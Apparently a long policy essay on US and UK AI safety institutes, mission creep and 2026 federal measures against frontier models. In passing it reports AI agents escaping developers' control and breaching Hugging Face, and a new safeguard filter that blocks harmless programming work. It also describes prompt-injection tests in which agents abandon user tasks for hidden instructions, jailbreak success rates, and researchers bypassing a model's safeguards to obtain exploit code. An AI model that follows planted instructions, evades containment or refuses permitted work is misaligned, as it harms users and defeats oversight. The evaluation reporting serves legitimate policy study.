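The centre published its first large study under the plan on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models (three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic) on 19 benchmarks.

Two of the tests were ordinary security work. In one, the evaluators hid malicious instructions in the material AI agents were handling, to see whether the agents would abandon the user's task and follow the hidden instructions. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model did so 12 times as often as those built on the leading American models. In the other, the evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique, and the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. These results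 would be useful to a company deciding whether to let DeepSeek's software read its email. The Biden-era centre might have run the same tests.

The political test was new. The evaluators asked the models a set of "politically sensitive questions", according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), and counted the answers that repeated inaccurate or misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's models gave four times as many such answers as the American models, though the rates were fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives rates of 5 percent for V3.1's English answers and 12 percent for its Chinese answers.

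There is a decent security case for this test. China's government requires companies to censor, and hundreds of millions of people could pick up a false version of history from a chatbot without knowing where it came from. Some of the questions presumably have factual answers, so marking them needn't be a matter of opinion. The test also only informs people, who can still use DeepSeek.

But to run the test, a government body has to decide which answers to political questions are misleading, which is the kind of judgement critics feared a safety agency would make. An official who has a list of sensitive questions about Taiwan and a way to score the answers could easily write another list about American elections or vaccines and use it to score American models. There is no sign that the centre has done so. A statute that limited the test to foreign government propaganda would make such a change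 harder, whereas a new statement could replace Lutnick's at any time.

The study also found that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. That is useful to buyers but has no obvious connection with safety. Lutnick used the study to advertise American AI, announcing that "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The centre's researchers may have measured everything honestly, but readers would trust a comparison more if the minister responsible for it were not also promoting one of the sides.

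The centre ran the political test regularly for a while. In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, NIST reported a "CCP alignment score" next to the results for coding and mathematics.

The test, which the Trump administration added in 2025, also gained a defender in the opposing party. In August 2026 the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained to the Commerce Department that the centre was refusing to publish its findings on Chinese content manipulation. This fits the pattern Higgs described, and it suggests that a future Democratic president might keep the test.

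### Fewer reports and no permanent director

The centre also lost two directors in 2026. In April the government hired Collin Burns and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that a Commerce official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary. Khanna, however, cites press reports that the White House had pushed both men out. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director.

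On 5 May the centre announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would submit new models for testing before release. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported that the Commerce Department later removed the announcement from its website.

The larger loss came in June, a week after Trump signed an order on AI security. Administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its model test reports while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials. Companies would keep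 submitting models, but the public would not see most of the results.

Members of Congress from both parties objected. Republican Senator Budd wrote to two White House officials to ask about the halt and stressed how important the government's ability to evaluate frontier AI would become (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The centre therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its tasks stayed the same.

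Control of the centre was meanwhile moving towards the White House. In the spring, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage it. In October, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to both men. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) repeats this account from the news website The Information, whose White House source attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

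By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that White House staff had asked the centre's officials to report to them informally. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the story as carried by ABC News, also says the centre still had no permanent head and was still not publishing its research. Critics feared the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

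The American centre would benefit from more funding. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, even though the American economy is several times larger than Britain's and most of the companies whose models both institutes test are American.

Congress has considered raising the figure. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte thought this too little for the number of tasks the centre would have. He proposed amendments to raise the amount to $100 million and remove the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew both. He admitted that nobody yet knew how much the centre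 needed. Even the larger authorisation would only have permitted later spending, not guaranteed it.

### Who widened the missions

The table lists the main changes in what the two institutes were supposed to do or publish.

| Date | Added | Dropped | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025, UK | Criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse | Bias and freedom of speech | Technology secretary |
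| June 2025, US | Foreign influence, AI competition, opposing foreign rules, dominance of standards | "Safety" in the name | Commerce secretary |
| July 2025, US | Published studies of Chinese models, including political narratives | None | White House |
| June 2026, US | None | Public reports on model tests | White House |
| October 2026, UK | More work on technical standards | None | Treasury |

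Politicians or their appointees made all of these changes. No public record shows staff at either institute asking for a new subject. This supports the expectation that ministers are more likely than officials to widen an AI institute's mission, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because officials who want a new programme usually ask for it in private and let the minister announce it. Wilson's account suggests that researchers would object to having to score answers about Chinese politics, but there is no record of staff objecting.

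Niskanen's theory fits the British institute's budget but not the American centre's. The UK institute had plenty of unmet demand for its original service, got more money and mostly stuck to its subject, as the theory predicts for a young bureau. Better models created the same demand for the US centre's work, but its budget stayed at $10 million. The pressure for more money came from legislators and OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests. OpenAI may want competent testing for its own sake, or it may prefer a friendly federal tester to fifty state regulators.

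Lutnick and the Action Plan gave the American centre more subjects to study without a matching increase in its budget. Researchers who work on price comparisons or party narratives therefore have less time to find out whether a model can evade human control. For someone who worries mainly about extinction, this lost time is probably a worse effect of mission creep than the direct harm from the extra work.

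Neither institute's history tests the ratchet effect, because the danger from AI hasn't receded and neither institute had emergency powers that could be withdrawn. But the American case shows that an agency can lose functions while the danger is growing. If safety bodies naturally entrenched themselves, the US centre should have been able to keep a permanent director and its right to publish, especially in a year when AI agents were escaping their developers' control.

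### Did mission creep fail to appear, or change sides?

Someone who doubts the forecast can make a good case from these events. Critics predicted that safety institutes would become censors and equity offices, but a Labour minister told the British institute to leave bias and free speech alone, and a Republican cabinet secretary denounced censorship while renaming the American one. Neither gained the power to stop a release or punish a company. The US centre is a tiny office that has struggled to keep a director, far from the permanent emergency control over computing that Bate expected.

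A conservative administration gave the US centre work on political speech, in the form of Chinese narratives, and on industrial policy, in the form of price comparisons and American dominance in standards. The administration justified this in the language of national security, which Lutnick had just accused others of abusing. Most of the forecasts had come from libertarians and conservatives, who instead expected a progressive agency to pursue "equity" by forcing developers to fix their models' treatment of minorities.

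Mission creep can happen lawfully and in public, so the term can apply here even though a cabinet secretary with authority over the centre openly changed its instructions. Foreign propaganda has some connection to the original purpose, since an adversary's AI system could be a security threat. Helping American companies win arguments about standards has almost no connection to it, and the critics were right about that part.

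The first reading fits Britain better, and the second fits the United States. British ministers wanted a narrower institute, American political leaders wanted a centre that would help them compete with China, and each got roughly what they asked for. The ambitions of the two staffs probably had little to do with the difference. If these cases are a guide, a safety institute without a statute will take on the politics of whoever is in charge of it. This worry is less partisan than the critics' original one, and it is harder for supporters of an agency to dismiss because they can't answer it by promising to hire better officials.

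The narrative test would be more worrying if the agency could block releases, but DeepSeek was free to ignore its score. The next change of party in Washington will still be informative, because a Democratic administration could drop the test, keep it for Chinese models, as Khanna seems to want, or write new questions for American models.

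## Did the emergency measures of 2026 recede?

The US centre can't block a model's release, but its parent, the Commerce Department, used export law in June 2026 to force one of the world's most capable models offline. The department lifted the controls 18 days later. The ratchet effect can be tested only when officials use a power in an alarm and then give it up, and the months since June have shown what the government kept.

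### An order that disclaimed licensing

On 2 June, ten days before the controls, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. He had called off a signing ceremony on 21 May because he thought an earlier version might cause American companies to lose their lead over China, according to Fortune's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). A paper from the Hoover Institution describes the signed order as a scaled-back version of that draft.

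The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals mostly with hacking. It told the National Security Agency (NSA) and several departments to build a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it. The order also gave the agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Officials would help choose those partners.

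Clause 3(c) says that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. But section 5 of the order leaves every department's existing legal powers intact, so the disclaimer didn't stop the Commerce Department from finding authority for a licence in an older law.

The order didn't create an agency either. It directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws and gave CISA more work despite its recent staff cuts. The order's testing scheme covered one kind of danger and was voluntary for developers.

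### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer networks. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

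The government learned of their report, and on the afternoon of 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control office, uses such letters to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for some transaction. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited both a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

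The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, even inside the United States. Export law already treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. So if a Canadian engineer in Seattle asked Fable 5 to fix a bug, the letter in effect treated the answer as an export to Canada. The licence requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

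Americans could still use the models legally, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes another difficulty. Many companies had built the models into their own software, so a request might come from an automated program that served staff in a dozen countries.

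Lawyers doubted that the department had this power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets a reply without seeing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The bureau had told companies in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export, and had said in 2016 that "potential access" to a technology is not a release of it. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau authority over remote access. The department could argue that foreign companies might train their own models on the answers, which would make access nearly as good as the technology itself, but the essay finds this argument unconvincing. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but a week later the controls were no longer in place for a court to strike down.

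The department began easing the controls on 26 June with a second letter that allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

### Two accounts of the danger

Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reason for it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic wrote that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Even so, it wants a law that lets the government block unsafe releases through a fair and open process.

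Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws. Every model the company tried, including the small and older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. The company had nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also interrupts harmless programming work more often, so some of the burden continued after the controls ended, and it fell on users who may not have known why the model refused their requests.

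Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, gave the administration's account to a House committee in July. He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). The press had reported that Amazon's chief executive raised the alarm with the White House. Kessler wouldn't confirm or deny that, but he said the decision was not based on a phone call. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review ordinary export licences, but he said a letter of this kind had not required their formal agreement.

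When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the US centre. But Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, because a model with excellent safeguards may still be too dangerous to spread widely. Outsiders can't check because the White House told the centre that same month to stop publishing its test reports.

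Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, so its view that the danger was minor deserves some suspicion. But its claim about weaker models is fairly specific, and other researchers could test it if they had the Amazon report. The administration hasn't published anything comparable.

### What the government kept

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions Lutnick attached to the withdrawal, citing a letter that Reuters saw. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

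Anthropic gave more detail about its side of the arrangement, promising government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and quick warnings about serious ways around those safeguards. It also promised to provide staff and computing power for joint research, and to work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation. None of it is legally required, but Anthropic will probably treat it as if it were, because it has just lost its best product for 18 days.

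OpenAI received no letter, but at the government's request it limited the late-June release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and expected to widen access within weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process wasn't quite the one his company thought best.

The administration finished the voluntary testing framework by 3 August but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House still hadn't published it. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) had meanwhile reported, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that the framework would leave out open models.

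On 29 September Trump and six companies announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which later White House statements call SpaceX. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The document also mentions future "laws or regulations" but doesn't specify them.

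A White House task force then added dates. It had formally adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by the end of the year. They also promised to set minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and to aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same day. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

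| Date (2026) | Measure | Binding or voluntary for developers | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | In force |
| 12 June | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding | Lifted on 30 June, but Commerce may reimpose them |
| Late June | Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Voluntary, at the government's request | Meant to be temporary |
| 30 June | Anthropic's commitments | Voluntary in form, but a condition of lifting the controls | No reported end date |
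| August | Testing framework | Voluntary | Finalized in August; still unpublished in September |
| 29 September | White House Accord | Voluntary | Companies carrying it out |
| 3 December | Deadlines for safety teams, auditors and standards | Voluntary | Due on 31 December and 31 January |

The only measure in the table that legally compelled a developer lasted 18 days. The government's formal powers returned almost to their original level.

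### Does this fit Higgs's stages?

A supporter of Higgs could still fit the year to his five stages. The first was the administration's light-touch approach before June. Expansion came with the order and the export controls, and maturity lasted about two weeks. Retrenchment began with the letter of 26 June and ended four days later. The period since then would be the new normality, in which companies show their strongest models to officials before the public sees them and report to a White House task force. The government is more involved than it was in the spring, so the retrenchment seems to have been incomplete.

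That satisfies three of Higgs's four conditions. The fourth is that the growth lasts, which nobody can judge after six months. Retrenchment after the First World War took about two years. The auditors the companies promised in December may not have started work yet.

The order is a bigger problem for this reading, because Trump signed it before the controls existed. On 11 June, the day before Lutnick's letter, an analyst would already have known about the classified benchmarks and the 30 days of early access, and would have expected a framework in August. Companies had also been submitting models for testing for nearly two years. Most of what exists now was already in place or expected, so an 18-day emergency can't have caused it. The analyst couldn't have predicted Anthropic's new commitments, the department's threat to reimpose the controls, or the idea that chatting with a model can be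 an export. Those are the likeliest remnants of the emergency, and they amount to much less than the full table.

She might reach a different answer if she dated the crisis from April, when Anthropic restricted an earlier model, Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. The order would then be part of the emergency response, and everything that came from it would count towards the ratchet. The wars and depressions Higgs studied have fairly clear beginnings, but alarm about AI builds over several model releases, so the size of the ratchet depends on which release one starts from.

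The other rival explanation is danger. LawAI reports that by 24 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK institute itself had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, including the July breach of Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the testing framework arrived a few weeks after such breaches, and Basu presents the September accord as Washington's response to them.

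The measures changed along with these events. In June, officials mainly feared that people would use a model to attack computers. The December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, calls for controls so that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The scope has therefore widened since June, but towards loss of control, a central part of existential AI risk. None of these measures regulates what models say about politics or how they treat minorities. However, officials help choose which companies get early access, and that could become a form of industrial policy, since a company that can use the best model to search its systems for flaws has an advantage over one that must wait.

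Neither a ratchet nor a response to danger explains the timing of the government's harshest measures. In June, a narrow way around one model's safeguards led to a worldwide shutdown. In July, AI agents actually broke into a company, and the government followed up with a secret voluntary framework and a one-page accord. If officials had been looking for an excuse to take power, as Higgs's opportunists do, the July break-in was a much better one, and measures matched to the danger would have been stricter in the autumn than in June.

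Politics and money probably explain more of the timing. Dean Ball noted in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, written while the models were still offline, that Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk, and that it supported Democratic candidates. He wrote that officials had judged a technical question hastily and with prejudice against the company. But he thought Anthropic had been naive to release Fable 5 without explicit approval, and that both sides were making things worse.

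The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says that several outlets attributed the withdrawal to industry complaints and fear of losing ground to foreign rivals, though officials didn't give those reasons. Anthropic also spent much of June lobbying in Washington. Rich companies that bear concentrated losses can evidently get a control removed quickly, as one would expect from Higgs's reasoning about interest groups.

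### A licence in practice?

Ball nonetheless thinks something lasting has happened. "In practice, you do need an explicit green light from the government now," he wrote. He had already concluded when Trump signed the order that it created a licensing regime in all but name. The left-leaning Center for American Progress agrees in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Ball says he is inclined to sympathize with the administration, so he isn't making a partisan complaint.

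The administration denies that it has a licensing system, and clause 3(c) supports the denial. But its officials have sometimes talked as if it had one. Lutnick announced in June that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the order.

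This threat is weaker the longer a review delays a release. Suppose a new model earns $20 million a day (the figure is invented). An 18-day shutdown would cost its developer $360 million. A government review that delayed the release by the full 30 days would cost $600 million, so a company that cared only about revenue would skip the review even if it were sure to be punished. But if most of the review overlapped with the company's own testing, it might delay the release by only five days, at a cost of $100 million. The same company would then accept the review if it thought the chance of a shutdown for skipping it was above about 28 percent.

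A real company would probably accept at a much lower risk, because nobody knew on 12 June that the shutdown would last only 18 days. Delay is also expensive in this industry. Willison (2026) quotes a later essay in which Ball argues that a company has only a few months to earn good money from a new model before competitors catch up. He adds that nobody will build $100 billion data centres to serve whichever hundred companies the government approves.

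Ball's claim is plausible for the few companies at the frontier, and OpenAI's behaviour over GPT-5.6 supports it. It is less convincing for the whole industry, since open models are exempt. "Licensing" is also a slightly generous word, because a licensing system normally has published conditions and a company that meets them can expect a licence, whereas Axios called this arrangement "ad hoc".

The secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the system is growing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director can both set the standard and decide which models meet it, and that there are no public criteria for trusted partners. If officials lowered the threshold next year to cover twice as many models, or added a test for something other than hacking, outsiders might never find out.

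On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish the framework, in a letter that ARI organised (ARI 2026). The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress to the free-market R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity. They warned that whoever controls early access could deny the public access, and that sharing the framework only with the biggest companies might help those companies capture the regulator. On that view, large developers have less reason to fight the voluntary system than they had to fight the export controls, so the system may well last longer.

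### An old power put to a new use

The US centre had only a small part in these events. The export bureau used its power under a trade law to take Fable 5 offline. Congress passed that law in 2018, before any of these models existed, and didn't vote on applying it to them. Critics therefore can't cite the shutdown as a case of a safety agency abusing its emergency powers. If the lawyers who doubt the letter are right, it is a case of mission creep in the export bureau, which went from controlling what leaves the country to controlling who may use a model.

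At the July hearing, the bureau also asked to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, although it hadn't added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. The request fits Niskanen's theory that bureaus seek larger budgets, but the money would pay for enforcing every kind of export control, and nothing connects it to the letter about Fable 5. Keith Self, a Republican on the committee, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement.

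Because the power existed before the crisis, lifting the controls didn't reduce it. The department can send another letter to any developer at any time, without declaring an emergency or asking Congress to renew anything. But the government gained no statute or court decision in 2026, and Higgs ranked those as the most potent gains from a crisis. The order, the framework and the accord all depend on the president, and a successor could drop them as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's order. The new definition of an export is also unsettled. When the controls ended, the bureau's website still carried the three old opinions saying that remote access isn't an export.

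## If the worry is sound, does it defeat the case for an agency?

Even if the critics are right that an AI agency would take on some subjects unrelated to catastrophe and keep some emergency powers for too long, Congress might still have good reason to create it. That depends on how much the agency would lower the risk of catastrophe and on what officials would do without it.

### Weighing creep against catastrophe

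Let C be the cost of a catastrophe and X the cost of mission creep if it occurs. Suppose an agency lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and has a 50 percent chance of creeping. (All these numbers are invented.) Leaving aside the direct costs of running the agency and obeying its rules, its expected benefit is 0.001 × C and its expected harm is 0.5 × X. The agency is worth having if

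0.001 × C > 0.5 × X, which means C > 500X

If the catastrophe kills all 8 billion people alive today, and each life is valued at $1 million, C is $8,000 trillion. Creep would outweigh the benefit only if it cost more than $16 trillion, roughly half of what the American economy produces in a year, and years of pointless audits of hiring software would cost far less than that.

But this assumes that creep doesn't affect the agency's original work. If staff spend their time on new subjects, the agency also reduces risk by less.

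| What creep does to the safety work | Change in risk if creep occurs (points) | Average change in risk (points) | Agency worth having if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.1 | −0.1 | C > 500X |
| Halves it | −0.05 | −0.075 | C > 667X |
| Ends it | 0 | −0.05 | C > 1,000X |
| Makes the agency slightly dangerous | +0.05 | −0.025 | C > 2,000X |
| Makes it as dangerous as it was useful | +0.1 | 0 | Never |

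Diverting staff can at most double the break-even point here, because there is a 50% chance that mission creep never happens. The case for the agency fails only if mission creep makes a catastrophe more likely.

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, commented on Tabarrok's post that the rules the most worried people want could themselves cause an existential catastrophe, either by leading to totalitarianism or by putting AI in the hands of governments that are worse than companies at making it safe. Even a small risk of this would cancel the benefit. If a creeping agency had a 1 in 500 chance of ending in a tyranny as bad as extinction, the expected harm would be 0.5 × 0.002 × C, which equals the expected benefit of 0.001 × C.

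A 1 in 500 chance of tyranny seems far too high for an office that can only publish test results, but less so for one that can seize models and halt all development. That risk also exists without an agency. Another commenter, Wei Dai, whose parents had lived under totalitarian rule, thought advanced AI itself made totalitarianism more likely and supported a pause partly for that reason.

An agency could do a great deal of direct harm if it delayed useful AI. Matthew Barnett pointed out in the same discussion that about 0.7 percent of people died each year before the pandemic. If advanced AI could prevent those deaths, a one-year pause would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points to benefit people alive now. Daniel Kokotajlo accepted this threshold for people who care mainly about the present generation, but guessed that a well-timed one-year pause would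 improve the odds by at least ten points. On Barnett's assumptions, if an agency lowered the risk by 0.1 points, a delay of more than about seven weeks would do people alive now more harm than good. The acceptable delay would be longer if AI prevented only some deaths, or if future generations counted.

The least certain number in the sum is the 0.1, since nobody has measured how much any agency lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe. If the true reduction were one in a million, creep costing $16 billion would defeat the case, and a badly run licensing system might cost that much. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that even a 5 percent chance of improving the transition to advanced AI would justify almost any realistic public spending. This is persuasive for spending on research and testing, but it doesn't extend to the power to block models, and the paper also warns against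 measures that would hold back innovation or backfire.

A libertarian who reasons as Nozick did may refuse to weigh an agency's harms against its benefits. For Nozick, rights limit what anyone may do to a person, however large the benefit to others. A firm that makes harmless tutoring software can therefore object to the agency's meddling even if the agency saves the world. Nozick left open whether rights must give way to prevent a catastrophic moral horror, but meddling with tutoring software wouldn't prevent one.

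Nozick's reasoning about risk also suggests a compromise. Creating an agency that has a 50% chance of violating people's rights is a risky act, so he might allow it if the government compensated the people the agency wronged. For example, a law could make the agency pay a developer whose model it had blocked without good grounds. This wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks such violations are wrong even with compensation, but it would give the agency a reason to be careful.

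### What officials do without a statute

The sum compares an agency with no agency, but the government can restrict AI companies without one. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to its Mythos model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific authority to block the model and no threshold for deciding when to do so. Anthropic could in theory have refused, at the risk of worsening its already poor relations with the administration. By mid-June the Commerce Department had used export law to force two of the company's models offline.

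Dean Ball, writing for Hyperdimensional that month, compared the episode to a country with a large drug industry and no Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In his story, the government insists that safety reviews are voluntary, then bans a promising cancer drug indefinitely because a few patients were hospitalized. The real FDA can refuse a drug only for reasons in its statute. It must explain the refusal in writing, and the company can appeal within the agency and then go to court.

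Ball doesn't want an FDA for AI, but he does want Congress to pass a law that puts "real guardrails on both industry and government". Elected politicians would decide questions such as how much catastrophic risk to accept. Competing private bodies under public supervision would handle technical ones, such as how serious a jailbreak is. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he complains that under the existing arrangement nobody, including the administration, knows what a company has to do to get approval.

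A year earlier Ball had been much more worried about what a law would do. He told 80,000 Hours that "regulation invites path dependency". His example was open models, which anyone can download and run. He didn't know whether they would stop a few companies from becoming too powerful or turn out to be a terrible idea, and he feared that an early law would settle the question by accident. He thought that being 60 or 70 percent sure of a forecast didn't justify imposing rules on everyone else. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a bill he drafted himself, proposed transparency duties for developers along with a three-year "learning period" to prevent a patchwork of precautionary rules.

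The two positions are compatible because in 2025 Ball was comparing regulation with waiting, and by June 2026 officials had stopped waiting. Improvised rules can also lock in a bad arrangement, since companies plan around whatever officials seem to want. But his earlier warning still applies to any statute Congress might write now.

Ball also has an interest in the outcome. Large developers gain from predictable rules, and Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that he would lead a team working on OpenAI's frontier AI policy. In July, Ball predicted that the administration would discourage the use of Chinese models. White House adviser David Sacks asked whether he was advocating regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the regulated companies. Ball answered that he wasn't recommending the policy, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts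 OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026).

People who don't work for developers have similar worries about informal control. Kristian Stout, a free-market scholar, praised the June executive order for rejecting mandatory licences. But in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026), he warned that the order's voluntary reviews could still favour established companies and give future administrations too much leverage.

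A critic can accept all of this and still oppose a new agency, because a statute that creates new powers leaves the old ones in place. If Congress set up a careful procedure for blocking dangerous models, an impatient president could ignore it and have the Commerce Department send another export letter. To restrain the government, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way federal officials could block a model on safety grounds. Few presidents would willingly sign such a law, though one might accept it in exchange for clearer powers.

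Courts already provide some protection against improvised powers. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* notes that a federal court in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in its dispute with the Defense Department over the supply-chain label. But lawsuits take time, and the June export controls ended before any court ruled on them.

### Before or after a disaster

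Winter and Bullock expect that an unprepared government will regulate late and too harshly once it realises how much is about to change because of AI. Expertise, secure testing and legal authority take years to build, so they want governments to start building them now while holding off on restrictions. If they are right, a critic who fears a sprawling agency should prefer a law written before a disaster to one written after it.

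The Patriot Act fits this prediction, since Congress passed a broad collection of old proposals within weeks of the 2001 attacks. Older examples fit it less well. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note that compares California's SB 1047 with the regulation of earlier technologies, describes how Congress passed steamboat safety laws in 1838, 1852 and 1871 after fatal accidents. Congress made each new law stricter because the earlier ones hadn't worked, but all three dealt only with steamboats.

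Britain's Red Flag Acts show that an early law can be much too harsh. The Locomotive Act of 1865 required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of any self-propelled vehicle, and limited speeds to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Parliament had heavy steam engines in mind, since nobody had yet built a practical petrol car. Parliament didn't free light vehicles from these rules until 1896.

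Early laws can also become too weak. SB 1047's $100 million minimum training cost would have weakened the bill as computing got cheaper. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* cites a projection that the cost of training a model with 10²⁶ operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. The bill would therefore have covered a model of this size in the first year but not five years later, even though the later model would be no safer.

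In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says a detailed law written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the most important risks. He says Anthropic had this trouble with its own voluntary rules, where a fixed list can lead staff to spend 95 percent of their effort on requirements that hardly matter. A legislature usually can't revise a law as easily as a company can revise its own rules.

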